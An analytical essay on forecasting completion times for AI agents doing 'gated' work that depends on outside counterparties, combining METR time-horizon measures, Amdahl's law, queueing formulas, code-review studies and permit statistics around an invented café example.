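Safety trials have a firmer minimum length. If a regulator wants to know how patients are doing two years after treatment, the trial takes at least two years. Simulation could shorten it only if the regulator accepted a prediction in place of the observation, and the regulator would first need evidence that such predictions were accurate.

In bargaining, one side can profit from delay. Suppose the café's premises rent for $6,000 a month, so each extra week empty costs the landlord about $1,400. If each week brings a 10% chance of finding a tenant who would pay $500 a month more on a five-year lease, another week of looking is worth about $3,000. The landlord therefore does better to wait, as long as the café's owner is unlikely to give up.

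A better agent could help the owner find other premises, which would make it riskier for the landlord to wait. But the landlord can have an agent too, and if it is good at finding richer tenants, the 10% goes up. Better agents on both sides might therefore shorten or lengthen the delay. The owner can always offer more rent for a quick signature, but that requires money rather than a better model.

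Many gates have more than one of these causes. A planning office may be short of staff and also legally required to consult the neighbours. Even if AI cleared the backlog, the consultation period would remain, so a forecast based on how quickly software can read plans would be too optimistic.

### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies are a hard test for the view that people and organisations set the pace, because these companies can change most of their own procedures without asking anyone. If human involvement slows AI down there, it will probably do so in most other places.

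Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people remained involved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives some of the report's figures. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, and the share of code changes with roughly that level of AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

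The 88% is the share of changes that needed people, and it doesn't measure how much of their time each change took. A change would presumably count whether a programmer typed two short corrections or rewrote half of it. The programmers are also colleagues at the same company, who can reply much sooner than a health department. The figure is therefore decent evidence that agents still needed help, but weak evidence about waiting for counterparties.

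Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The lab had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu stopped short of claiming the process runs on its own. Kavukcuoglu also said people would continue to oversee it.

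The report and the interview don't necessarily conflict. The report's code figures end in September, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after all the releases. AI can also contribute a lot to better models before it makes the whole research process measurably faster. But "a major factor" is not a measurement, and the head of a lab has an interest in crediting its technology for a successful autumn.

OpenAI described its own mixed results in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, without human help. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI said that people were "still central" to AI development.

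The 46% looks low beside METR's 27-hour horizon. On the curve used earlier for the café, an agent with that horizon would complete 87% of three-hour tasks. But if the two to four hours are the working times of OpenAI's own researchers, much of the difference may come from whose working time is measured. METR found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as its own maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes an insider three hours would be a task of 15 to 54 hours in METR's unit, and the same curve would predict success rates of 62% to 36%.

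At Anthropic, by contrast, METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, which Mowshowitz considers several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. The three companies used different measures, so it is hard to tell whether their research is speeding up at different rates. None of the results would help much in predicting how long other people, such as a landlord, take to reply.

### Would competition remove the gates?

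The main objection to this view is that slow institutions lose out to faster ones. A supplier that answers in seconds will win business from one that answers in five days. Cities that approve kitchens in a week will attract restaurants from cities that take six weeks, and a company that lets its agents act without approval may overtake one that checks everything. People will also look for ways around any step that nobody can speed up.

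*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor posted on the forum LessWrong, makes a version of this argument about countries. Its author thinks the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones. The author also argues that although the effects of AI may well arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies such as electricity.

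Competition between AI companies is strong. Anthropic said it redacted evidence from METR's assessment to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Companies are also loosening some of their internal controls. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that agents at the lab now control part of its computing budget, decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, and carry them out. That presumably removes some points at which a person would have approved an experiment. Google DeepMind has not disclosed how much computing power the agents control, and Kavukcuoglu said full recursive self-improvement was still far away.

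Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competition to build better models leaves most of the limits on their effects in place. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they describe a long causal chain between a more capable model and its impact on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives companies, governments and individuals many chances to influence the result. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI. For example, a company that gives its agents more computing power still needs the government to issue a building permit.

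Rushing can also be expensive. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024, 14 months after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the accident may not have been decisive, but losing the permits probably hurt Cruise.

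The objection is most persuasive where counterparties have rivals and projects can move. Suppliers compete with one another, and a company planning a data centre can choose between states. But a café that needs to be on a particular street has only one health department, which doesn't lose customers by being slow. Competition between applicants doesn't help much either, because café owners who all file a day sooner still join the same queue. Restrictions that protect someone can persist despite strong demand, as the bans on AI legal advice that Kapoor and colleagues criticise have done.

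But their reply is partly a recommendation, since the guide says that many of the limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems. A limit can be removed even when there are good reasons to keep it. A city that wanted more cafés, for example, could cut its 30-day notice period to a week even if that left neighbours too little time to object.

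## The case that time horizon is the wrong unit for gated work

The two previous cases differ on how fast time horizons will grow on gated work. A third view is that agents don't yet have a time horizon on gated work. To calculate one, somebody has to decide how much help the agent gets and what counts as success. METR made those decisions for self-contained tasks, but nobody has made them for building permits, so there is no time horizon for permits to check its software trend against.

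### A three-year horizon, with or without a manager

In his January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time horizon paper, asked whether an AI with a three-year time horizon would still need a manager's feedback. METR's tasks can't be used to answer that question because they include no repeated exchanges with a person.

The agent's time horizon on the café's applications would depend a lot on how much the owner helps. If the owner answers every question, such as how many seats there will be and whether the ovens use gas, the agent might handle applications that take a person 40 hours. If the owner is on holiday and the agent has to guess, it might manage only four-hour ones. The same model would then have two horizons, a factor of ten apart. To publish just one, METR would have to fix how much the owner helps and give the people it times an equally helpful owner.

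Officials vary in helpfulness too. One might phone to explain which drawing is missing, while another returns the whole file marked "incomplete". The agent's success rate would then depend partly on how helpful the official was.

METR could get around this by hiring people to act as the permit office, with fixed instructions on how helpful to be. That would define a horizon for one kind of office, though not for every real one. It would also be slow, because a realistic eight-week wait would turn a two-week evaluation into one of more than two months. Kwa's note mentions that METR has to trade off realism against cost when it designs tasks.

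### When good work can still fail

METR's curve assumes that an agent's chance of success approaches 100% as tasks get very short. At a gate it may never get that high, because a counterparty can turn down faultless work. If the counterparty accepts a share *r* of faultless applications and rejects all the others, the curve becomes

$$p_{\text{success}} = r \cdot \sigma\big((\log h_{\text{agent}} - \log t_{\text{task}})\cdot \beta_{\text{agent}}\big)$$

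An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours on self-contained tasks, and the *β* of 0.86 used earlier, would have a horizon of about 15 hours if the counterparty accepted 80% of faultless applications, and about four hours if it accepted 60%. If the counterparty accepted 50% or fewer, the agent would not succeed half the time at any task length. A landlord with three equally good applicants accepts one in three, so even a perfect agent would have no 50% horizon on leases.

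Kwa describes a similar problem at high reliability. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, so every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero. METR can repair broken tasks, but it can't eliminate failures caused by other people's decisions, such as a landlord choosing another tenant.

A test could instead compare how often an agent and experienced tenants get a lease from the same landlord. If each succeeded a third of the time, the agent would be as good as the tenants at getting the lease. That comparison would be useful, but it would produce a success rate rather than a length of time.

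### Why hour-long horizons did not automate hour-long jobs

In 2025, when the best models had horizons of about an hour, the research organisation Epoch AI asked why people still did so many tasks that take less than an hour, such as writing emails. It answered that horizons vary between domains, shrink when a task needs high reliability, and leave out the context that real work depends on.

To take an extreme example of the first point, a similar analysis based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. At the other extreme, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, according to Kwa's note.

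A permit application would count as an eight-hour task whether the city accepts drawings by email or requires an online portal with maps to click on, but the two versions could belong to different domains. For the email version, the agent mostly has to write and draw. The portal also requires the visual computer skills on which METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. A gap of that size would reduce a 27-hour horizon to between 16 and 41 minutes, though the gap may have narrowed since METR measured it in 2025.

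Even "computer use" may be too broad to count as one domain. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critique of METR's measure, points out that practically all mental work can be done on a computer. METR (2026) wrote that revising its task set in January had highlighted how important it is to define which tasks it wants to measure.

Time horizons shrink quickly as the required success rate rises. Epoch AI noted that a naive extrapolation put the one-hour horizon below one minute at 99% success. According to Kwa, some jobs are worth automating only at 98% success or more, particularly if mistakes matter and are hard to spot. Signing a five-year lease is probably one of those jobs. The curve for a 27-hour horizon reaches 98% at about 18 minutes, but nobody has tested whether the curve holds at such high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different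 tasks at each length, while METR's whole January set had 228 across all lengths.

Doubling the horizon also does not halve the work left for people. Kwa expects that an AI that needs help half as often will fail in more complicated ways, which take longer to sort out. If the café's owner used to help the agent ten times for 15 minutes each, and now helps it five times for 30 minutes each, the owner has saved no time.

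Epoch AI's point about missing context is the most relevant to gated work. The essay considers why an AI couldn't have dealt with some emails its author had received. For one about a possible job, the AI wouldn't have known whether he was interested or when he was free. For another, it would have needed to know what he had said in an earlier conversation.

Software can supply some of this. Epoch AI considered calendar access easy to arrange. Recording people's conversations would be harder, because of privacy, security and social norms.

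But some context doesn't exist yet when the agent needs it. If the health department asks whether the café will fry food, typing the answer takes a minute, but the owner may not have decided. The agent may also have to apply before it can find out how strictly an official reads the ventilation rules. A longer horizon on self-contained tasks is weak evidence that an agent can cope with missing context of this kind.

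### What the November tasks change

The tasks that METR added in November 2026 are a little closer to gated work. A researcher can call a model's evaluation design useless, as METR's staff did, which makes the researcher more like a permit official than an automated test is. But in the two open-ended tasks that Newsroom America describes, no outsider replies halfway through and sends the agent back to work.

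The headline figure of 27 hours doesn't cover this open-ended work, and a task on which every design failed can't yield a 50% horizon for it. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and said a fuller understanding would take much more work. So the new tasks don't settle Kwa's question about the manager.

METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 comes closer to repeated interaction because people and models worked on the task together, although there was no counterparty. The pilot measured active human time, which would also be a sensible unit for a permit. An agent that reduces the owner's share of the work from eight hours to one is useful however long the department takes to reply.

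### One permit in several units

Researchers have suggested several replacements for one person's working time as the unit. To compare them, suppose the building permit's eight hours consist of three on the floor plan, three on wiring and plumbing, and two on forms. The café's city takes eight weeks to decide, while a neighbouring city would decide the same application in eight days. With an agent, the owner spends one hour, worth $100, and pays $20 for computing. The café is already paying $6,000 a month in rent. All these numbers are invented.

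| Measure | Eight-week city | Eight-day city |
|---|---|---|
| One person's working time | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Large team's calendar time, up to submission | 3.5 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Large team's calendar time, up to the decision | about 8 weeks | about 8 days |
| Owner's active time with an agent | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Labour and computing cost with an agent | $120 | $120 |
| The same cost plus rent during the wait | about $11,200 | about $1,700 |

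Cotra reported that her colleague Tom Cunningham suggested using the large team's calendar time. Three people working in parallel could prepare the permit application in three hours, plus half an hour to check that their drawings agree. Adding more people wouldn't shorten that much.

In general, let *W* be the total work, *C* the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, and *Q* the wait for the decision. Then

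$$\text{solo time} = W + Q, \qquad \text{team time} = C + Q$$

The difference is *W* − *C*, or 4.5 hours for the permit. It measures how far the work can be divided, and the wait cancels out. Waiting for outsiders is separate, because extra colleagues can't make the building department read faster. If the clock runs until the decision, the permit looks as difficult as a software project that occupies a large team for eight weeks. The same drawings would look seven times easier to get approved in the neighbouring city.

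Cunningham's suggestion makes more sense for the long software projects it was meant for. Suppose every project that would take one person between 100 and 1,000 hours takes a large team about 40 hours. An AI that became able to do 40-hour team projects would then jump from 100 to 1,000 hours on the solo scale. For this reason, Cotra thought solo horizons might start to grow faster than exponentially. Such a jump would matter for software, but it wouldn't mean agents had become ten times better at getting permits.

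Another option is to measure a task by its total cost, which is people's pay plus the AI's computing bill. This includes handovers and reviews without anyone having to decide whose time to count, and it values an expert's hour above a beginner's. The people who provide the human comparison could also use AI, which helps because few people now want to do long software jobs without it. The computing bill isn't always small. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers run up $23,000 a day in bills for coding agents.

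If cost is the unit, a task can seem to get easier just because AI has become cheaper. A separate, fixed set of tasks for each period would help. The price a customer pays is no substitute for the cost of doing the work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

Labour and computing costs also leave out the wait. If we add the café's rent, waiting accounts for about 99% of the cost in the slower city. The owner would care about this total, but it would barely change if the agent became twice as good.

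The remaining proposal is to record several features of each task, which could include the labour cost, the calendar time, what somebody would pay for the result, and how much information people gave the AI along the way. Recording that information would help with the manager problem, because it would distinguish an agent that asked the owner a dozen questions from one that asked none. For gated work, useful additions would be the number of gates and the share of competent applications that each counterparty accepts.

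A portfolio describes the permit best but is the hardest measure to forecast with. Most people have some sense of what a 40-hour task is, but a list of eight numbers is hard to interpret. Each extra feature also needs more data. Kwa says METR had too few tasks to add more than a couple of parameters to its curves, and no comparable set of gated tasks exists yet.

### Can a crude unit still show progress?

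Defenders of time horizons can accept most of this and still find the measure useful. Its main advantage is that it puts GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, and GPT-5, with a horizon of a few hours, on one scale of human working time. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that most benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to 100%, and that there is no obvious way to compare scores on an old benchmark with scores on its harder replacement. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions, rose from 13.4% to 44.7%, but this doesn't show how much progress came before the exam existed.

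The growth rate also matters more than the exact level. Kwa still stands by the long-run slope of the trend, despite his cautions about individual models, and Epoch AI emphasizes the doubling time more than the current horizon. A somewhat arbitrary convention can give a meaningful slope if METR applies it consistently. If each year's models faced the same simulated permit office, with the same amount of help from the owner, the trend would be informative even if the level meant little. Fithian recommends reading new time-horizon benchmarks together with diagnostic plots, which in this case could show whether longer applications are harder for AIs.

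This defends the unit well, but it doesn't justify applying the software slope to gated work. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out meaningfully slower trends even on the tasks needed to automate software engineers' jobs. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work inside AI companies already shows a much slower trend. He calculates that METR-based estimates of the horizon at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

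The size of the gap is uncertain. For the best models on 1 September, Naam gives a METR-based figure of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI's is about 12 minutes. But he reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's own November figure was 27 hours at 50% success, or roughly five hours at 80%, and using the 80% figure reduces the ratio to about 27. Much of the remaining gap could again come from timing the tasks by how fast insiders do them, if OpenAI did that.

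That wouldn't explain a difference in growth rates, because a constant factor doesn't change the slope. Four months of data from one company is still a short trend, and these tasks had few, if any, outside counterparties. Naam also makes his case in time horizons, so the unit is useful even to someone who thinks METR's chart is misleading.

Progress by AI agents would be harder to track with real permit offices than with simulated ones. METR can keep the same tasks for years, but a city may change its forms, staff or rules between tests. An agent's approval rate could then go up because a new official was more lenient, even if the agent's applications were no better.

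## How much waits and rejections change completion dates

The café's owner mostly wants to know when the permit will arrive. That depends on how fast the agent works, how long each counterparty takes to answer, and how often each counterparty sends the application back.

### A formula for gates in sequence

Take one gate first. An office needs *L* days to answer each submission and sends it back with probability *r*, and the applicant always tries again. There is always a first submission. There is a second with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. The expected number of submissions is therefore 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*), and the expected wait is *L*/(1 − *r*). For several gates in a row, the waits add up. If the paperwork takes a person *W* days and an agent works *s* times as fast, the expected calendar time is

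$$T = \frac{W}{s} + \sum_i \frac{L_i}{1-r}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the café has opened and its owner wants to serve wine at tables on the pavement. The city takes 10 days to answer about the tables, the landlord takes 20 days to consent, and the licensing office takes 30 days to decide. The landlord and the licensing office each want to see the previous approval first. The paperwork takes a person five days.

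| Who applies | Chance of being sent back | Working time | Expected waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5% | 5 days | 63 days | 68 days |
| Agent, 20 times faster | 5% | 0.25 days | 63 days | 63 days |
| Agent, 20 times faster | 20% | 0.25 days | 75 days | 75 days |

The agent does five days of work in a quarter of a day, but the wine arrives less than five days sooner. The person finishes first if the counterparties send back 5% of the person's submissions and more than about 12% of the agent's.

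Where rejections are common, the agent has even less room for error, and being careful matters much more than being fast. Suppose each counterparty rejects 60% of the person's submissions, a realistic figure for some permits. The expected waits then total 150 days, and the agent loses its whole advantage if just over 61% of its own submissions are rejected. Getting that rate below 59% would save as many days as working 20 times faster.

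### Amdahl's law

The small gain from speed is an example of Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967. It applies when only part of a process gets faster. If that part takes up a fraction *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

*S* stays below 1/(1 − *f*) however large *s* becomes. Paperwork takes up about 7% of the person's 68 days, so the agent that is 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.075, and an instantaneous agent would speed it up by 1.08. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives a milder example. If producing a design takes a fifth of the time and becomes 20 times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1.235, and faster design work could raise that to at most 1.25.

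The same law appears in forecasts of AI research. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa assumes that automated tasks take almost no time, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). He guessed that AI could automate 25–50% of the work in January 2026, for a speed-up of between 1.33 and 2. As AI improves, *f* rises, and at 99% the formula gives a hundredfold speed-up. In gated work, *f* can't rise as high, because even a better model can't automate the landlord's 20 days.

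Kwa assumes that extra work on fast tasks can't make up for slow ones, and he calls this assumption conservative. Sometimes extra work can make up for them, for example when an agent writes to five suppliers and takes the first good answer.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a LessWrong post by Steve Newman, started a long discussion of how far the law limits AI forecasts. One commenter expected automation to be more even than Newman did, leaving fewer slow tasks to hold up the rest. That may be right for tasks AI can learn, but more even automation wouldn't shorten a wait for somebody else's decision.

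### Finishing sooner and finishing more

The owner can gain much more by filing all three applications at once, if the counterparties allow it. The project then takes as long as the slowest gate. This table assumes that the applicant completes all the paperwork before filing anything.

| Who applies | One after another | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Person, 5% sent back | 68 days | 37 days |
| Agent, 5% sent back | 63 days | 32 days |
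| Agent, 20% sent back | 75 days | 40 days |

A person who files everything at once finishes 26 days before an agent that files one application at a time. In general, calendar time depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, called the *critical path*.

Faster work can also increase the number of projects completed without making each one finish much sooner. A person who spends five days on each application package could complete 50 packages in a 250-day working year by starting new ones while waiting for answers. The agent could complete 1,000, unless so many applications lengthened the queues, but each would still take about two months. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes this distinction using Gustafson's law, a counterpoint to Amdahl's law in which extra capacity goes into solving more routine problems in the same time. The extra capacity would matter a lot to a company opening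 hundreds of cafés but very little to an owner with one.

In software development, programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged changes per engineer. The engineers had nearly reached that target after ten months. But after adjusting for author, month and size, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer than other changes to get from first human review to merging, and 22% longer overall. Pull requests had tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

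The 22% figure doesn't prove that AI authorship caused the delay, since the company may have used AI for changes that were harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the company got nearly twice as many changes per engineer without getting each one sooner.

### What slow replies do to a deadline

The formula assumes that waits are fixed, that rejections are independent and equally likely every time, and that corrections take no work. But an agent may learn from a rejection or repeat the same mistake, and waits vary. If waits vary independently of rejections, the formula still gives the right average when *L* is the average wait, but it doesn't give the chance of meeting a deadline.

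We can see why if the average waits for the wine and tables stay the same, but nine replies in ten take half the average and the tenth takes 5.5 times the average. The landlord then usually answers in 10 days but sometimes takes 110. With 5% of submissions sent back, the agent's expected total is 63 days in both versions.

| Deadline | Chance of finishing, fixed waits | Chance of finishing, long-tailed waits |
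|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 0% | 63% |
| 75 days | 90% | 72% |
| 150 days | over 99% | 88% |

With the long tail, the agent will probably finish within a month, but it has a 12% chance of still waiting after five months. Someone who knew only the average would be far too pessimistic about the first deadline and too optimistic about the other two.

Real email reply times have a long tail like this. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) examined 187 million emails between pairs of Yahoo users. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, but the average was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours. A few very slow replies made the average about 25 times the median.

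These figures are probably too favourable for most gates. The users in each pair had sent each other at least five replies, so they knew each other or had some reason to write back. The reply times also leave out messages that never got an answer. Kooti and colleagues found that people who received more email answered a smaller fraction of it. An owner writing to an unfamiliar landlord will probably wait longer and be less likely to get a reply.

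Researchers have disagreed about the exact shape of the tail. Albert-László Barabási's *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* fitted a power law and explained it with a model in which people deal with their most urgent tasks first and leave the others waiting. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* argued for a log-normal curve, whose tail eventually thins faster. It also pointed out that Barabási's data didn't record which emails were replies, so an unrelated message sent three days later could count as a reply.

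The longest waits for replies to letters may be even harder to forecast. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* found that the times Einstein, Darwin and Freud took to answer letters followed a power law with an exponent of 3/2. If that curve continued indefinitely, waiting four times as long would only halve the share of eventual replies still to come, and the average wait would be infinite. Real correspondence ends at some point, but this is still a good reason to forecast with percentiles rather than averages.

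An agent can make some very long waits less likely by asking two suppliers instead of one, which takes little extra work. If each supplier has a 10% chance of being very slow, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that both are very slow is only 1%.

Official statistics can also show how much a deadline matters. US federal agencies write environmental impact statements for projects likely to have large environmental effects. Statements completed between 2021 and 2024 took a median of 2.4 years, and 39% were finished within two years, according to *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (The White House, 2025). A developer with two years of funding would therefore usually have run out of money before the statement was finished, even though the median statement took only about five months longer than that. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines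 (2010-2024)* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, 28% shorter than in 2020. These times include the agencies' own work as well as any time spent in a queue.

A forecaster also has to choose comparable cases. GAO, the US government's audit office, measured how long the Defense Department took to award a contract after requesting offers. In 2022 the median was 29 days for contracts worth between $250,000 and $50 million, and 255 days for larger ones. An average across all defence contracts would be a poor forecast for either group.

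### How much of a permit's time is waiting

In the wine and tables example, about 93% of the person's calendar time is waiting. The share is lower for building permits because applicants spend a lot of time correcting their submissions.

*Permit Review Metrics* (2025), from the City of Fairfax, Virginia, separates the time an application spends with the applicant from the time it spends with city staff. The figures are averages for permits issued in the 180 days before 10 September 2025. The last column is the value of *r* that would produce the average number of submissions.

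| Permit | Total | With staff | Staff share | Submissions | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home alteration | 2.3 weeks | 1.0 weeks | 44% | 1.63 | 39% |
| Commercial alteration | 6.8 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 46% | 2.29 | 56% |
| Fitting out commercial premises for a tenant | 11.6 weeks | 4.7 weeks | 41% | 2.5 | 60% |
| New house | 59 weeks | 51 weeks | 86% | 3.57 | 72% |

The third row is closest to the café, though it covers only 10 permits. The new-house figure is unusually high partly because the city can't issue the permit until it has approved a separate plan for grading the land.

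The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections' *Construction Permit Performance* similarly puts the total time for a permit at roughly twice the time in the city's control. For commercial additions and alterations, the city takes up to 58 days on three-quarters of permits, compared with a goal of 30.

An agent could therefore save more time on permits than the first example implies. If it made the applicant's part of the Fairfax fit-out permit 20 times faster, the total would fall from 11.6 weeks to 5.1. That is a best case, because the applicant's 6.9 weeks could include waiting for an architect, deciding how many seats to have, or finding money for a fee, and an agent can't speed up all of these.

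The formula can include this correction time. If fixing a rejected submission takes a person *C* days, then

$$T = \frac{W}{s} + \sum_i \frac{L_i + rC_i/s}{1-r}$$

For the Fairfax fit-out, staff took 1.5 weeks over a first submission and 1.4 weeks over each later one, and applicants took 3.1 weeks to resubmit. With these figures and an *r* of 60%, the formula gives about 8.3 weeks, leaving 3.3 weeks unexplained. Payments and other steps outside the reviews may account for some of that time. The formula is still useful for comparing agents, but a forecaster should check it against total times before relying on its dates.

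*Building Consent System Statutory Performance Monitoring* (Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, 2026) reports that New Zealand building authorities asked for more information on 70.6% of building consent applications in the year to June 2026. The median application took 24 working days with such a request and eight without one. Applicants took a median of nine working days to respond.

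The requests may not have caused the whole 16-day difference, because complicated buildings get more of them. For the simplest houses, authorities asked for more information on 60% of applications, and the median response took five days. For the most complex houses, the figures were 84% and 19 days. A request also sets an application back less than a rejection does, because the authority can resume where it stopped.

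Official targets can understate how long a decision takes. New Zealand's authorities have 20 working days to process a consent, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant. They met this limit for 94.8% of consents in the June quarter, but the chance of getting a decision within four weeks of applying was much lower.

### Whether agents get more rejections

None of the permit statistics show which applicants used AI. Code review allows a comparison between agents and people, since both submit changes to the same projects.

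*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Anthropic's Claude Code and 567 made without it, by the same developers in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the agent-assisted changes and 91.0% of the others. The median times to merge were close, at 1.23 hours for the agent-assisted changes and 1.04 hours for the others. Among merged changes, 54.9% of the agent-assisted ones and 58.5% of the others needed no revision, a small difference that could be due to chance. The agents were from early 2025 and people had chosen to submit the agents' work, so these results are not a forecast for a current agent acting alone.

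*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found a much larger gap in five projects, where maintainers merged 41% of agents' changes and 80% of people's. Nearly all the agent changes came from Devin, an autonomous coding agent. Somebody other than the author approved 35% of agents' changes and 53% of people's. Maintainers merged about 95% of the approved changes from both groups, so the agents fell behind at the approval step. It isn't clear whether reviewers objected to the code or trusted agents less.

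Many of these failures are final refusals, which the formula for *T* leaves out. If a counterparty accepts a share *a* of submissions, sends back a share *r* and refuses the rest for good, an applicant who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability *a*/(1 − *r*). Small differences in the chance of success grow over several gates. At the acceptance rates that Watanabe and colleagues found, 59% of agent-assisted projects and 75% of the others would pass three independent gates.

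Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that agents' changes on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, merged several times faster than people's. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-authored changes took longer.

Much of the difference may come from changes that had no independent reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent, while 21.5% of people's changes had no independent reviewer. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent changes took six minutes or less, while those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. A developer who merges their own agent's work isn't a counterparty, so forecasts for tasks that wait for other people or institutions should use the independently reviewed changes.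 This choice needs care, because some of Agarwal and colleagues' results reversed depending on whether they counted that developer as an independent reviewer.

Studies also disagree on how often reviewers send AI's work back. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds, but He and colleagues found no difference.

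Code review has a long tail too. In two large projects that make software for running language models, the median change merged within about a day, but the slowest tenth took more than two weeks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Changes can also wait to be merged after reviewers accept them. *The Impact of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Code Review Process* (2025) cites research in which this wait made up 29–63% of the time in review.

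### Forecasting each part separately

A forecast of a completion date should estimate the agent's competence, the waits and the rejections separately:

1. List the gates, and mark which ones have to wait for others.
2. For each piece of work, estimate the chance that the agent can do it competently, and how long it will take. Use results from the same kind of work where they exist.
3. Find out how long the counterparty takes, including its slowest tenth of cases. Check whether its figures include time spent waiting for the applicant.
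4. Estimate how often it sends submissions back and how often it refuses them for good. Start with its record for similar applicants, and adjust for the agent only if there is evidence of a difference.
5. Simulate the project thousands of times, drawing a result for each piece of work, wait and decision, and count how often it finishes by the deadline.

If one office handles several gates, a staff shortage could slow them all, so the simulation should let those waits rise together. The waits may also need revising if institutions speed up or get overloaded.

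The odds of getting through a single gate can be calculated by hand. Suppose the café is in New Zealand and its agent needs a decision on a building consent within 24 working days. With a 27-hour horizon and the curve used earlier, the agent has a 74% chance of preparing a usable eight-hour application. About 71% of applications attract a request for information, and half of those get a decision within 24 working days. If 95% of the rest also get one in that time, which is a guess based on the authorities' record, the overall chance of a timely decision is 63%. If the two chances are independent, the agent has a 47% chance of both preparing a usable application and getting a decision in time.

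| Change to the forecast | Usable application | Decision in 24 days | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 63% | 47% |
| Horizon doubles to 54 hours | 84% | 63% | 53% |
| Half as many requests for information | 74% | 79% | 59% |
| Agent always prepares a usable application | 100% | 63% | 63% |

The third row assumes that an application that avoids a request is processed as quickly as those that never had one, which is optimistic for complicated buildings. The doubling in the second row would take about 3.6 months at METR's latest rate of progress. Further doublings would bring the agent closer to 63%, but it could exceed 63% only if it drew fewer requests than the average applicant, answered them sooner, or dealt with a faster office.

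## Whether agents can wait, follow up and learn from slow replies

The New Zealand forecast assumed that the agent makes no mistakes after it files the application. If the agent overlooks a fifth of the authority's requests for more information, its chance of preparing a usable application and getting a decision within 24 working days falls from 47% to 41%. METR's software tasks can't be used to estimate how often an agent would overlook such requests, because the tasks don't include any.

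Waiting sounds like doing nothing, but it includes several jobs that an agent can get wrong.

| What the agent has to do | How the café's agent could fail |
|---|---|
| Know how much time has passed | It chases the landlord after an hour, or never |
| Notice the reply | It doesn't look in the junk folder, where the health department's question is |
| Avoid acting too early | It orders the espresso machine before anyone has approved the kitchen |
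| Remember its commitments | It forgets that it promised the landlord an answer by Friday |
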